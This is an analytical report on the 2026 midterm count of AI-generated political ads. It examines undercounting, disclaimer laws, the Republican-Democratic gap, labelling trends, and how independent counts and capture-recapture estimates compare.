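In October, Ridout talked to reporters mainly about growth. He told Rogelberg that $137 million was a large number, especially after a cycle with almost no spending on AI ads. Erika Franklin Fowler co-wrote the Salon article with Franz and Ridout. Its subheading attributes the lack of disclosure in many AI ads to a patchwork of state laws, though an editor may have written that line.

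Neither the May nor the September release estimates how many ads the counts miss. The causes of the undercount give some idea, because some leave out a few ads for a few days and others could leave out hundreds permanently.

### What sponsors have to disclose

No federal law requires an AI disclaimer. Some campaigns include one voluntarily, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), and Democrats hoped to require disclosure if they won back Congress in November.

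The *AI Ads Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which is before the Senate, would probably not have made counting easier. Introduced on July 27, it would extend existing bans on falsely claiming to act for a campaign and on fraudulent fundraising to cover fraud committed with generative AI. Its official description does not mention disclaimers.

Greenwood said in October that 30 states require some sort of disclaimer, but that total may include states with other kinds of law. In June, the law firm Wiley counted more than 30 states with any law on AI in political ads, in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. The number that require a disclaimer is therefore about 30 at most, and possibly lower.

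The laws are also narrow. Wiley describes the disclaimer laws, including those in New Mexico and Mississippi, as rules for deepfakes, which require a clear visual or audio label on a political ad that contains one. A sponsor in such a state could presumably show an invented crowd or factory without a label, because it does not imitate a real person.

Texas instead bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In 2026 that period began on about October 4. The ban may have kept some ads off the air in the last month, but it gave coders no label to look for, and it did not apply to general-election ads that ran over the summer.

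Disclaimer laws therefore help most in finding ads the project would probably have found anyway. Coders tend to notice deepfakes of well-known politicians, and reporters tend to write about them. An AI-made street scene is harder to spot, and the law is less likely to require a label on it. If one method misses an ad, the others are likely to miss it too.

Even a disclaimer can be easy to overlook. Rogelberg did not mention one in the Ken Paxton ad that shows an AI-generated James Talarico writing in a Bible. But *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, an El País article by Dale Leal (2026), reports that a notice appears at the bottom of the screen after 20 seconds: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." The project could therefore have found this ad by its disclaimer, but someone who watched only the first half would have missed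 it.

### AI that nobody can see or hear

Dale Leal's description of the same ad also suggests how people recognise AI. Talarico's face and voice seemed real. Apart from the notice, the signs of AI were an unbelievable scene and some odd details. He starts writing with a pen and ends up drawing his own crowned face in crayon, on a Bible that seems to be open at the first page.

If the ad had shown Talarico at the same desk signing a letter, a coder would have had much less evidence of AI use. Stock footage is even harder to judge, because viewers do not know the people in an ordinary clip of a handshake or a family at breakfast and cannot compare it with anything real. The clip may also last only two seconds. As video generators improve, they make fewer visible mistakes, so the project's coders have to rely more on whether a scene is plausible, but most scenes in political ads are plausible.

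One of the ads in Tuquero's article is close to this kind. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, published six ads with AI-generated content over several days in June. Most of those Tuquero describes show a fake Talarico, but one shows a woman telling another about a new language called "Talarico". On its own, that ad could pass for a sketch with two actors. It was probably easier to recognize as AI-generated because the group had released it alongside much more obvious fakes.

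Sound is harder to check than pictures. In February, Connecticut Public (2026) reported on an ad in which Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, used an AI imitation of the voice of his Democratic opponent, Maura Healey. The voice had only an "almost imperceptible robotic tinge", and the ad didn't disclose the use of AI. Listeners could still tell that something was wrong, because Healey seemed to be criticising her own record. They would have no such clue if a campaign used AI in place of a hired narrator. A coder would have almost no chance of noticing that AI had read "paid for by" and the name of the committee.

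Shortsleeve's campaign presented the clip as a radio ad but posted it on social media. An ad that aired on radio would apparently not have counted, because the AI tally did not cover radio.

AI-written scripts are practically undetectable, since a sentence about property taxes reads the same whether a consultant or a chatbot wrote it. Even careful viewers can't identify these scripts unless the sponsor discloses that it used AI.

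Sponsors have some reason not to disclose their use of AI. Greenwood reports that in an October survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 84 percent of likely voters found it unacceptable for a campaign to imitate its own candidate's voice with AI. Such an imitation could save a recording session and would be very hard to detect, so a campaign that used one would risk little by staying silent but could face criticism if it disclosed it. Tuquero cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. That fear may have stopped some campaigns from using AI and led others to use it without saying so.

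### What the consultants' survey adds

The best outside evidence of hidden use is the association's earlier survey, in which 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI for work at least once a week and nearly half said they used it several times a day. Greenwood mentions that political professionals have used AI for tasks such as script drafting and voiceovers, both of which can end up in an ad without any detectable sign of AI use.

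AdImpact's database of 57,000 unique political ads covers more than a decade, or roughly 10,000 ads per two-year cycle. If the 2026 cycle was about average, the project's 220 ads were around 2 percent of all political ads. The wide gap between 2 percent of ads and 83 percent of professionals suggests that the project missed many ads.

The survey does not show how many, however, because it counted people rather than ads. The 83 percent would include a fundraiser who uses a chatbot every morning to write emails but never works on ads. Someone who does make ads might use AI only to summarise polls. Greenwood does not say how many people the association surveyed or how it chose them, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

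Even a low rate of unnoticed AI use would make the count far too low. If 5 percent of the other 9,780 ads contained AI-made pictures or sound that nobody noticed, the project would have missed 489 ads and found fewer than a third of those with AI-made content. The 5 percent is hypothetical, but it is far below the 83 percent in the survey.

The size of the undercount also depends on which uses of AI count. If ads with scripts drafted with a chatbot are included, the true number could be in the thousands, and a list based largely on watching ads would always fall far short. If only AI-made pictures and voices count, the shortfall is smaller.

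### Coding delays and news coverage

Some ads were missing only because the team hadn't coded them yet, particularly in May, when coding had barely begun. By October the work was moving faster, and Ridout told Dale Leal that the team was adding AI ads to its database "virtually every day".

About a month after the September count, Ridout estimated that the list had passed 200 ads and that spending had risen by more than $20 million, to over $100 million. The project's count through October 11 was $137 million. If his estimate was close to the actual total in early October, sponsors would have spent more than $30 million in about a week, roughly three times the average for that period. More likely, he was being cautious or the project had not yet added up all the latest spending.

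Delays were most likely to keep new ads out of the total. The project published its October total on October 15, four days after the data ended. For an ad that first ran on October 9 to be included, AdImpact had to capture it and someone had to identify it as AI-made within six days. But the list was growing by only about 11 ads a week, so a one-week delay would have left out about 5 percent of it. When the project found a late ad, it could add all the spending on it so far, so this part of the undercount should shrink over time. An ad whose use of AI can't be detected could stay off the list forever.

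News coverage causes a different problem, because reporters favour striking ads in prominent races. The earlier reports that Tuquero lists as sources include stories about the Texas primaries, the imitation of Healey, and deepfakes attacking Thomas Massie and Ed Gallrein in a Kentucky House primary. Reporters would be unlikely to cover a generated sunrise in an ad for a state treasurer. The project's list probably contains too few such uses and too many attacks on well-known people, so it is a poor sample of how sponsors use AI.

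### Millions of views, few dollars

The spending total can be a poor measure of an ad's audience. In another Citizens for Sanity ad, an AI-generated Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Tuquero reports that people viewed the ad millions of times online.

The group did pay to reach some of the audience for its AI ads. Meta's Ad Library, which covers paid ads, showed Tuquero that the ads had received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so one person can account for several. Tuquero does not say how much the group spent or how many of the impressions were for the singing ad. Since 1.4 million is less than the singing ad's "millions" of views, some of those views must have come from elsewhere, probably including X, where the group had also posted it.

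The Facebook ads probably cost little. At $15 per thousand impressions, for instance, 1.4 million impressions would cost $21,000, or $3,500 for each of six ads. The average ad on the project's October list had about $620,000 in spending. Outside groups paid an average of $1,308 for one showing of a television ad in October 2024, so $21,000 would have bought about 16 showings.

Even if AdImpact recorded this spending correctly, the singing ad would have added very little to the project's dollar total, and the free views on X would have added nothing. This problem is separate from the undercount Franz described, because even a complete and accurate total of spending on AI ads would still be a poor measure of how many people had seen them.

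### Could some ads be on the list by mistake?

The project could also have listed ads made without AI, which would raise the count. Its main safeguard is the team's confirmation step, which the September note mentions only for ads flagged by coders. As worded, the rule let the project list an ad based only on a news story or a report from AdImpact, without checking the ad itself, although the team may have checked those ads too.

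Convincing fake footage is unlikely to be wrongly labeled as AI. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that before AI, such fakes would have required a full movie studio, and few candidates would have gone to the trouble. So when an ad appears to show an opponent singing in a dress, AI is by far the most likely explanation. Crude composites, heavy filters and awkward stock footage are more likely to be mistaken for AI.

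The team's confirmation step matters even if coders are usually right, because they watch so many ads that a small error rate could add up. In an invented example, if coders watched 5,000 ads made without AI and wrongly flagged 1 percent, they would send 50 to the team. If the team rejected 40 of those, the other 10 would make up about 5 percent of a 220-ad list. Without the confirmation step, all 50 would be on the list.

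Software could help with some of the doubtful cases. When Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, posted a picture of what looked like a female Talarico, Google's Gemini identified most or all of it as made or edited with Google's AI. That is better evidence than a coder's impression, but a negative result would not show that an ad was made without AI, since the sponsor could have used another company's tool.

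A better test would give coders a mix of ads whose makers had privately said whether they used AI. This would show how often coders miss AI and how often they see it where there is none. Without such a test, the case for an undercount rests on the fact that an ad has to look or sound suspicious to someone to be wrongly listed, but coders can miss an AI-generated ad simply because it looks like any other.

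### What does "at least" mean?

"At least 220" is a safe claim about the number of ads. It would be wrong only if the project had listed more ads by mistake than it had missed, which is very unlikely with perhaps 10,000 political ads in the cycle and so many undetectable uses of AI.

The figure of "at least $137 million" is somewhat less certain, because AdImpact's prices can be too high as well as too low. Suppose that 5 percent of the money went to wrongly listed ads and that AdImpact overestimated the rest by 10 percent. Sponsors would then have spent about $118 million on the AI ads the project correctly identified, and the ads it missed would have to have cost at least $19 million for the total to reach $137 million. Dale Leal reports that AdImpact put all political ad spending at more than $10 billion in late October. If just 0.2 percent of that, or more than $20 million, went to AI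 ads the project missed, the true total would still be at least $137 million.

Both counts are minimums only under the project's broad definition, which includes ads with even a few seconds of AI material. The 220 figure is not a minimum for deepfakes or for videos made entirely with AI, because some of the ads on the list are neither.

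## Who paid for the AI ads, and how many were labelled?

Republican or conservative sponsors paid for 70 percent of the AI ads in the May count and 81 percent in the October count. The share of ads with an AI disclaimer fell from 48 to 27 percent over the same months. The party gap is almost certainly real, although the search may have exaggerated it. The fall in labelling is more doubtful, because a better search would have lowered the labelled share even if sponsors had changed nothing.

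| | May | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share of ads | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| Republican share of spending | – | 83% | 88% |
| Democratic share of ads | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Democratic share of spending | – | 14% | – |
| Other sponsors' share of ads | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| Ads with an AI disclaimer | 48% | 31% | 27% |
| Share of spending on ads with a disclaimer | – | 22% | – |

The May release did not break down spending, and press reports on the October count gave only the Republican share of it.

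The percentages imply that Republican ads rose from about 23 to 131 and then 178, while Democratic ads rose from 6 to 18 and then 26. By October the list had about seven Republican ads for every Democratic one.

In May the Wesleyan Media Project described the sponsors of the remaining ads as having no obvious partisan or ideological leaning. In September it mentioned issue ads and ads for independent candidates. Greenwood describes the remaining October sponsors as independents and groups working on "ostensibly non-partisan issues". Some of these groups may have favoured a party, but even if all 16 or so of the other ads in October had been Democratic, Republicans would still have led by 178 to 42.

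The gap between the parties widened faster in spending than in number of ads. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) puts the Republican total at about $120 million of the $137 million, which leaves at most $17 million for Democrats and everyone else. Republican sponsors accounted for roughly $54 million of the $57 million the project added to its tally between September and October.

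Some of that lead may reflect higher prices, since Republicans relied more on outside groups in Senate races and so paid more per ad. If the AI ads followed that pattern, the Republican share of showings was lower than 88 percent.

The Republican share of spending had gone from 83 to 88 percent, so a rise to 90 would be unremarkable. This also makes it more likely that the 90 percent Republican share Deck reported after the election was a share of spending and not of ads.

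### Did Republicans simply advertise more?

Republicans spent more on advertising overall, so they would have led the AI count even if both parties had been equally likely to use AI. The Wesleyan Media Project put Senate ad spending from September 28 to October 11 at $267 million on the Republican side and $196 million on the Democratic side. The Republican share of that spending was 58 percent, well below the party's 88 percent share of the AI count.

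The comparison is rough because the spending figures cover two weeks of Senate races, while the AI tally covers the whole cycle and many other contests. AI ads were also unusually common in Texas, where Republicans had a bigger spending advantage, but even there Republicans accounted for only about 73 percent of Senate spending in those two weeks. If the national Senate figures are typical, Republicans spent at least five times as large a share of their ad money on AI ads as Democrats did.

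Contested Republican primaries could have raised the early Republican share. In June, Axios reported that both sides used AI widely in the Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th district, including in an ad with deepfakes of Thomas Massie holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen. The project classifies ads by sponsor, so attacks on either Republican candidate would have counted as Republican ads. But the Republican share had risen by September, when most primaries were over.

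That rise from 70 to 80 percent is less striking given that the May tally had only 33 ads, so each one accounted for three percentage points. Republicans sponsored about 82 percent of the ads the project added over the summer, and their share in May would have been the same if four more of those 33 ads had been Republican.

### Were Democratic ads harder to find?

Coders are less likely to notice AI-generated backgrounds than deepfakes. If Republicans mostly used AI for deepfakes of opponents and Democrats mostly used it for backgrounds, the project would have found more of the Republican ads even if both parties had made the same number.

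The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively in attack ads, although reporters would have trouble noticing AI in other ads. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times passage saying that Republicans commonly used AI to place opponents next to polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

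Not all of these attacks are easy to recognise as AI-generated. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) describes an ad in which Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, walks beside New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and reminds him not to say "affordable". The line is a stronger clue than the picture, because two politicians from the same party walking together is an ordinary scene.

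The make-up of the list allows a rough test of the search explanation. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, puts the share of ads with AI-generated versions of real politicians at nearly half. If that means 105 of the 220 ads, and Republicans sponsored all of them, Republicans would still have sponsored 73 of the other 115 ads and Democrats 26. Even on this assumption, which favours the search explanation as much as possible, Republicans lead by almost three to one among ads without a fake politician. The list only includes ads that somebody noticed or that carried a disclaimer, so the test can't rule out a large number of Democratic ads that went unnoticed and had no disclaimer.

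The Democratic share fell from 18 percent in May to 11 percent in September, which also suggests that the narrower search in May wasn't missing Democratic ads. If it had been, the wider search in September should have found some of them and raised the share.

The project counted 178 Republican AI ads and 26 Democratic ones, so it would have to have missed 152 Democratic AI ads for the parties to be level. It could conceivably have missed that many. If the cycle produced about 10,000 political ads and each party made half of them, 152 would be 3 percent of the Democratic ones. For each party's share of the AI ads to match its share of Senate spending, the project would have to have missed only about 105.

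But both answers assume that the project found every Republican AI ad, which it surely didn't. The true numbers for the two parties would be equal only if the project was about seven times as likely to find a Republican AI ad as a Democratic one. If it found half of the Republican ads, for instance, there would have been 356 on each side, and the project would have missed 330 of the Democratic ones.

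Unnoticed AI use was probably less lopsided. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants found that 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones used AI daily, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*. Suppose the project missed 489 ads, as in the earlier example with a 5 percent rate of unnoticed use, and these split between the parties in the same ratio as daily use in the survey. The full list would then have 455 Republican ads and 238 Democratic ones. Republicans would still lead, but their share would drop from 81 to 64 percent.

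The 64 percent figure is only an illustration, because daily use of AI at work is a weak guide to what ends up in an ad. A breakdown of the labelled ads by party would be better evidence, since disclaimers identify subtle uses of AI as readily as obvious ones, but the September release doesn't include that breakdown.

### Why would Republicans use more AI?

Travis Ridout told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about how their own side will react. He expects Republican voters to respond neutrally or favourably to AI ads because Republican leaders, including Trump, have supported building AI infrastructure. According to Raw Story, he added that Democrats face more reputational risk "when using a tool that they are arguing should be regulated".

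Polling only modestly supports the claim about voters. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed data centre construction in their area. The difference is in the direction Ridout expects, but it is small, and people who oppose a nearby data centre may not object to AI ads.

Greenwood reports that in a poll from the consultants' foundation, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Even if the other 5 percent were all Republicans, and Republicans were half of the electorate, nine in ten Republican voters would have objected. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that neither the right nor the left trusts AI. She thought Ken Paxton would have done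 better to rely on James Talarico's real quotes.

This suggests that Republican campaigns were relying more on people tolerating deepfakes than approving of them. It doesn't refute Ridout, because people who object to deepfakes in a survey may still enjoy one that mocks the other party.

Party leaders may influence the partisan gap in AI use more than voters do. The Bulwark's *The Slop Doctrine*, an opinion essay, argues that suspicion of AI is growing at roughly the same pace among Republicans and Democrats, while politicians on the right have embraced AI imagery and those on the left have not. Suspicion could still be higher in one party, but the similar pace makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to what voters want.

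The White House had been posting its own AI-generated images and videos. Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, defended a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff by saying that his team was doing it "just like the White House". In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* pointed to the administration's AI memes and predicted that Republicans would be more willing to exploit the technology. It was published seven months before the project's first count, so its explanation was not devised to fit the numbers.

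Republican strategists told Axios that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones, and the party's Senate campaign committee had used AI for more than half a dozen spots by then. Strategists quoted in The Express Tribune also called AI videos persuasive and good for satire, as long as campaigns use them ethically. But Democrats would save money too, so cost can't explain the gap unless Democrats have some reason to hold back.

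Axios found that many Democratic operatives worried about AI's effect on privacy and their own jobs. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. The strategist Larry Huynh said that many Democrats were using AI but that he saw more scepticism in his party than among Republicans.

Democratic strategists also argued that fabricated attacks could alienate voters, according to Tech Times UK. Talarico built part of his campaign on that idea. In one ad, he walks past a wall of televisions showing AI attacks on him and says he doesn't need AI because the truth about Paxton is bad enough. Another ad carries the notice "Made by humans, not AI." Other Democrats would have undercut his message by running deepfakes.

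The parties were not united on using AI in ads. Some operatives warned Axios that deepfakes could make voters see the people behind them as dishonest. Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat, used AI to some extent in the Texas Senate primary. In September, spending on Democratic AI ads averaged about $620,000, compared with $510,000 for Republican ones, but with only 18 ads, a single large purchase could account for the difference.

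Reputational risk and the example set by party leaders seem to explain the figures best. In the survey, Republican consultants were about 1.3 times as likely as Democratic ones to use AI every day, but Republican sponsors had seven times as many ads on the list. A general difference in enthusiasm for the tools could not easily produce a gap that large. Much of it probably comes from how willing each party was to use AI where viewers would notice it.

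### Did sponsors become less likely to label their ads?

The number of ads with a disclaimer rose from about 16 in May to 51 in September and 59 in October, but their share of the total fell because the project's count of unlabelled ads grew much faster. The project's search alone could have caused that faster growth.

Suppose sponsors run 100 AI ads and put a disclaimer on 20 of them. Researchers first look for disclaimers and follow the news. They find 16 of the 20 labelled ads but only 16 of the 80 unlabelled ones, so half of their list is labelled. Coders then watch the remaining ads and find 2 more labelled ones and 32 more unlabelled ones. The list now has 66 ads, 18 of them labelled, so the labelled share has fallen from 50 to 27 percent even though the sponsors did nothing differently.

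In this example, both shares are also too high, since only 20 percent of the ads had a disclaimer. The actual figure of 27 percent is probably too high for the same reason. Raw Story reports that the project could identify many of the ads only because they ran in states that require disclosure. Erika Franklin Fowler said that some uses of AI would be hard to recognise without a disclaimer. Unlabelled ads of that kind would seldom reach the list.

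The project could also have made the opposite error, counting a labelled ad as unlabelled, if it listed the ad because of a news report and then overlooked the disclaimer. The Texas Tribune describes a video by Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, in which the narrator mentions AI only at the end. Someone looking for small print on the screen could miss the mention. But such mistakes would have to be common to outweigh the unlabelled ads that nobody noticed.

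The fall from May to September is therefore weak evidence about sponsors, because the project widened its search over the summer.

The change from September to October is a better test because the method apparently stayed the same. About 15 percent of the 56 ads added in those weeks (8 or 9) had a disclaimer, compared with 27 percent of those added over the summer. Labelling may have really declined, but coders may also have become better at spotting unlabelled AI, and a few sponsors with many ads could have shifted the figure.

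A single sponsor could have affected these figures. Raw Story reports that Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, had posted at least 22 AI attack ads since April and that only a few disclosed the use of AI. If about that many unlabelled ads had been added to the list in the autumn, they would have been a large part of the 56. The effect on the full October list would have been much smaller, since removing 22 Blakeman ads, 3 of them labelled, would raise the labelled share only from 27 to 28 percent. Many of his ads may never have been on the list, because posting a video is free.

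His campaign also shows that a labelling law doesn't guarantee a label. Axios reported that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican AI ad in the governor's race for allegedly lacking a notice, and that the Republican side called the ad satire. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, an Associated Press story (Goldin, 2026), reported in September that AI ads were still running without disclosure despite state laws.

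Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants said that a disclaimer can make an honest ad look untrustworthy, and her group wants federal rules that would require one only for deceptive uses. A sponsor who used AI to generate a harmless background might reasonably think a warning would mislead viewers more than help them. The project's 27 percent doesn't separate those ads from deepfakes, so it doesn't measure how often sponsors hid a deception.

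In September, 69 percent of the AI ads had no disclaimer, but those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. Average spending was about $550,000 for an unlabelled ad and $345,000 for a labelled one.

Sponsors with large budgets may have been less willing to label their ads, or may have spent more in states that didn't require labels, such as Texas. Another possible explanation is the way the ads were found. A reporter, AdImpact or a coder had to notice an unlabelled ad, which was more likely if it had a large budget. In Oklahoma, for example, a group spent more than $200,000 on television for an unlabelled ad that showed the Democratic candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. If the group had instead spent $2,000 showing it on Facebook, the ad might have been missed unless it carried a disclaimer.

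## How do the counts compare with those of AdImpact, CNET and others?

Independent counts of AI ads would be the best check on the Wesleyan Media Project's totals, but a search found few. It found no count by AdImpact or by CNET, a technology news site, although either may have published one. It did find a count by NBC News from March 2026, an archive that a research team compiled for the 2024 elections, and a few narrower efforts covering one state or one candidate. Most other figures in circulation come from the project itself.

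| Count | Period | Number found | Estimated spending | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | November 2025 to about March 22, 2026 | At least 15 ads | – | Federal, state and local races |
| The project, May count | January 2025 to about May 24, 2026 | 33 ads | $19.7 million | Broadcast television, CTV and digital |
| Archive described by NYU's center | 2024 elections | 71 examples | – | Political communications |
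| The project, 2024 cycle | 2023 and 2024 | – | Less than $50,000 | – |

A dash means that the detail did not turn up.

### At least 15 ads by March

The NBC figure is known mainly from retellings. NBC News Clone's *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries*, a rewritten version of the network's story, reports at least 15 ads "featuring AI-generated content" since November. That definition is close to the project's, but it is unclear how NBC's reporters identified AI content. Political Bytes' *AI-Generated Political Ads Raise Disclosure Concerns Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026), from a site that calls itself an "AI-Powered Newsroom", repeated the number on March 22, also citing NBC.

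Another site, The Slop, attributes the same count of 15 ads to Biometric Update, a trade publication about identification technology. Biometric Update was probably repeating NBC's number, so these look like a single count.

NBC had found at least 15 ads by late March. The project's count closest in date, from May, included only 13 ads from before April, so at least two of NBC's ads were missing from it.

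NBC and the project may not have counted the same kind of ad, so the gap between their totals is not necessarily direct evidence of an undercount. NBC included radio, according to Political Bytes, while the project's AI tally apparently did not. The Slop describes the races as ranging from school board contests to Senate campaigns, and a school board candidate may never buy an ad that AdImpact detects. The project also followed news coverage, so its staff had probably seen NBC's story by May and could have added any ads that qualified. Differences in what each organisation counted therefore seem a more likely explanation than oversight, at least for a gap of only two ads.

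NBC's count is more useful for judging how quickly AI ads spread in the spring. It includes 15 ads between November and late March, or about three a month, so the pace may have risen only three- or fourfold in April. The project's list alone suggested a tenfold jump, from less than one new ad a month. The two counts are compatible because most of the project's 13 ads could also have premiered during the winter.

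### Other partial counts

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics described an archive of AI in political communications. The researchers behind it found only 71 examples for 2024 after several months of work. They called the task nearly impossible, partly because online platforms shared so little information.

If all 71 had been paid ads on the project's list, its 2024 total of less than $50,000 would average at most about $700 per ad, roughly the price of one television showing. More likely, the project missed many of the paid ads, and others were free posts. The archive somewhat supports the suspicion that the 2024 baseline is too low, but it lacks the dollar amounts needed to correct it.

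Narrower searches can be more thorough. Before the Texas primaries, The Texas Tribune reviewed five months of ads on Facebook and YouTube. A reporter who checks every ad that one state's candidates ran on two platforms could find a $500 Facebook ad that a national search would miss. Raw Story, with a similarly narrow focus, counted at least 22 AI attack ads by Bruce Blakeman, a tenth as many as the project's entire national list had in October, though some of Blakeman's may have been free posts.

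### Headlines that repeat the project's count

Several figures from the autumn look like separate findings but restate the project's numbers.

| Published figure | Where it appeared | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 170 ads, $80 million | Franz and Ridout, October 6 | The project's September count |
| More than 70 percent of ads without a disclaimer | Rogelberg, October 21 | The 27 percent with one in the October count |
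| More than 200 ads, over $100 million | Dale Leal, October 24 | Ridout's estimate for early October |
| $120 million of Republican spending | Tech Times UK, October 26 | 88 percent of the $137 million in the October count |
| $187 million | Deck, November 12 | Probably a later update by the project |

The $120 million figure covers only Republican candidates and their allies. It is the easiest to mistake for a competing estimate because it appeared in a headline five days after Rogelberg reported $137 million.

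Dale Leal's article came out eight days after Greenwood's but gave a lower total, because it relied on an older estimate.

### Why two careful counts would differ

In a campaign's last months, counts can differ substantially because they end on different dates. The project's tally grew by about 11 ads and $11 million a week in the autumn, so two teams using identical methods but stopping two weeks apart would have differed by about 22 ads and $22 million.

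Definitions can make an even bigger difference. Of the 220 ads on the October list, about 105 showed AI-generated versions of real politicians, and about 59 had a disclaimer. A newspaper that counted only ads with fake versions of politicians would have reported about half as many as the project, even if it found every one, and one that searched only for disclaimers would have reported about a quarter as many.

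The choice of which media to cover affects a tally's ad count and its dollar total differently. Including free posts on X could add dozens of ads but no spending. Leaving out connected television might remove few ads, since many also run on ordinary television, but it would remove a good deal of money. Two lists could therefore have similar ad counts and very different dollar totals, or the reverse.

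Which ads a list misses depends on how its compilers searched. The project's coders also watched ads themselves, so its list should be longer than one compiled from press coverage alone. If a newspaper using the same definition and dates had found more ads than the project, that would be a much more serious sign of an undercount than the two-ad gap with NBC.

### What would agreement with AdImpact prove?

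If AdImpact published a count close to the project's, the match would be weak confirmation, because the project depends on AdImpact at three stages.

An ad that AdImpact's system never detected would have no spending estimate, and the project's coders might never see it, so both lists would probably leave it out.

The second stage is identifying which ads use AI. The Wesleyan Media Project could list an ad solely because AdImpact had identified it as AI-made. If AdImpact was wrong, the ad could appear on both lists, and their agreement wouldn't show that it was AI-made.

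The third is the price, which the project takes from AdImpact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both organisations listed the same ads, that sponsors had spent $100 million on them, and that AdImpact's prices were 20 percent too high. Both would report the same total, $120 million, which is $20 million too high.

Disagreement between the counts would be more informative. If the project adopted every AI ad that AdImpact reported, AdImpact's count on any given day should be no higher than the project's, apart from delays. An AdImpact count of 60 on October 11 would suggest the project had found at least 160 of its 220 ads by other means. A count of 300 would mean the project had rejected many of AdImpact's ads, hadn't received them, or was using a narrower definition.

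Press counts have a related problem, because the project could include any newspaper's published list in its next count. NBC's 15 ads were a fairly independent check in March, before the project had published anything, but by May the project could have copied them. A reporter starting a list in September could also begin with ads that the project's directors had mentioned in interviews.

### Could overlapping lists reveal the missing ads?

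Researchers can sometimes use two lists to estimate how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

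With ads, the first list takes the place of the marked fish. If one list has *n*₁ ads, a second has *n*₂, and *m* ads are on both, then the second list suggests that the first one found a share *m* / *n*₂ of all the ads. Dividing the length of the first list by that share gives the estimated total:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In this example, the first list has 220 ads, as the project's did in October. The second list is invented and has 100 ads, 80 of which are also on the first. Since the first list contains 80 percent of the ads on the second, it presumably contains about 80 percent of all AI ads. The estimated total is therefore 220 × 100 / 80, or 275. The two lists together have 240 different ads, so an estimated 35 are on neither list.

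This works only if being on one list doesn't change an ad's chance of being on the other. The lists also have to cover the same dates and media and use the same definition, and someone has to match the ads correctly, including different versions of the same ad.

This calculation can't be done with the real counts because nobody has published how many ads any two lists share. NBC's 15 ads and the project's 13 from before April could have any number in common, up to 13. The formula would give a total of 15 if all 13 were shared, but 39 if only five were. Lists this short would produce a very uncertain estimate even if the overlap were known.

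### When one list feeds the other

Copying between lists increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sponsors ran 400 AI ads and the project finds 160, or 40 percent. A data firm working separately finds 100, of which 40 are also on the project's list, as expected if the two searches are independent. The formula then correctly gives 400.

Now suppose that the firm sends its list to the project, which adds some or all of the 60 ads it had missed.

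| Ads the project copies | Project's list | Shared ads | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 400 |
| 30 | 190 | 70 | 271 |
| 60 | 220 | 100 | 220 |

Copying brings the project's list closer to the true number but makes the estimate worse. In the last row, everything the firm found is also on the project's list, so the formula implies that the project has missed nothing, although 180 ads are still missing. Whatever the true total, when one list contains all of the other, *m* equals *n*₂ and the formula returns the length of the longer list.

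The project's actual rules are close to the case in the last row. If the project listed every ad that AdImpact reported as AI-made, comparing the two lists would give an estimate of 220 AI ads for October, whether sponsors had run 250 or 5,000.

Even independently compiled lists can overlap enough to make the formula's estimate too low, because some AI is much easier to notice. If there were 100 obvious deepfakes and 300 ads with subtle uses of AI, and two teams each found 80 percent of the deepfakes and 10 percent of the rest, each would list 110 ads. The lists would share about 64 deepfakes and three subtle ads. The formula would give 110 × 110 / 67, or about 181, less than half of the true 400. It would also leave out ads whose AI nobody could detect, since they couldn't appear on either list.

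Mismatched coverage causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. For example, a second list might have 100 ads, of which 50 were free posts or radio spots that the project didn't count. If 40 of the other 50 were on the project's list, using all 100 would give an estimate of 550, while using only the 50 that met the project's rules would give 275. Ads outside those rules would also have to be removed from a list like NBC's, which included radio, before comparing it with the project's.

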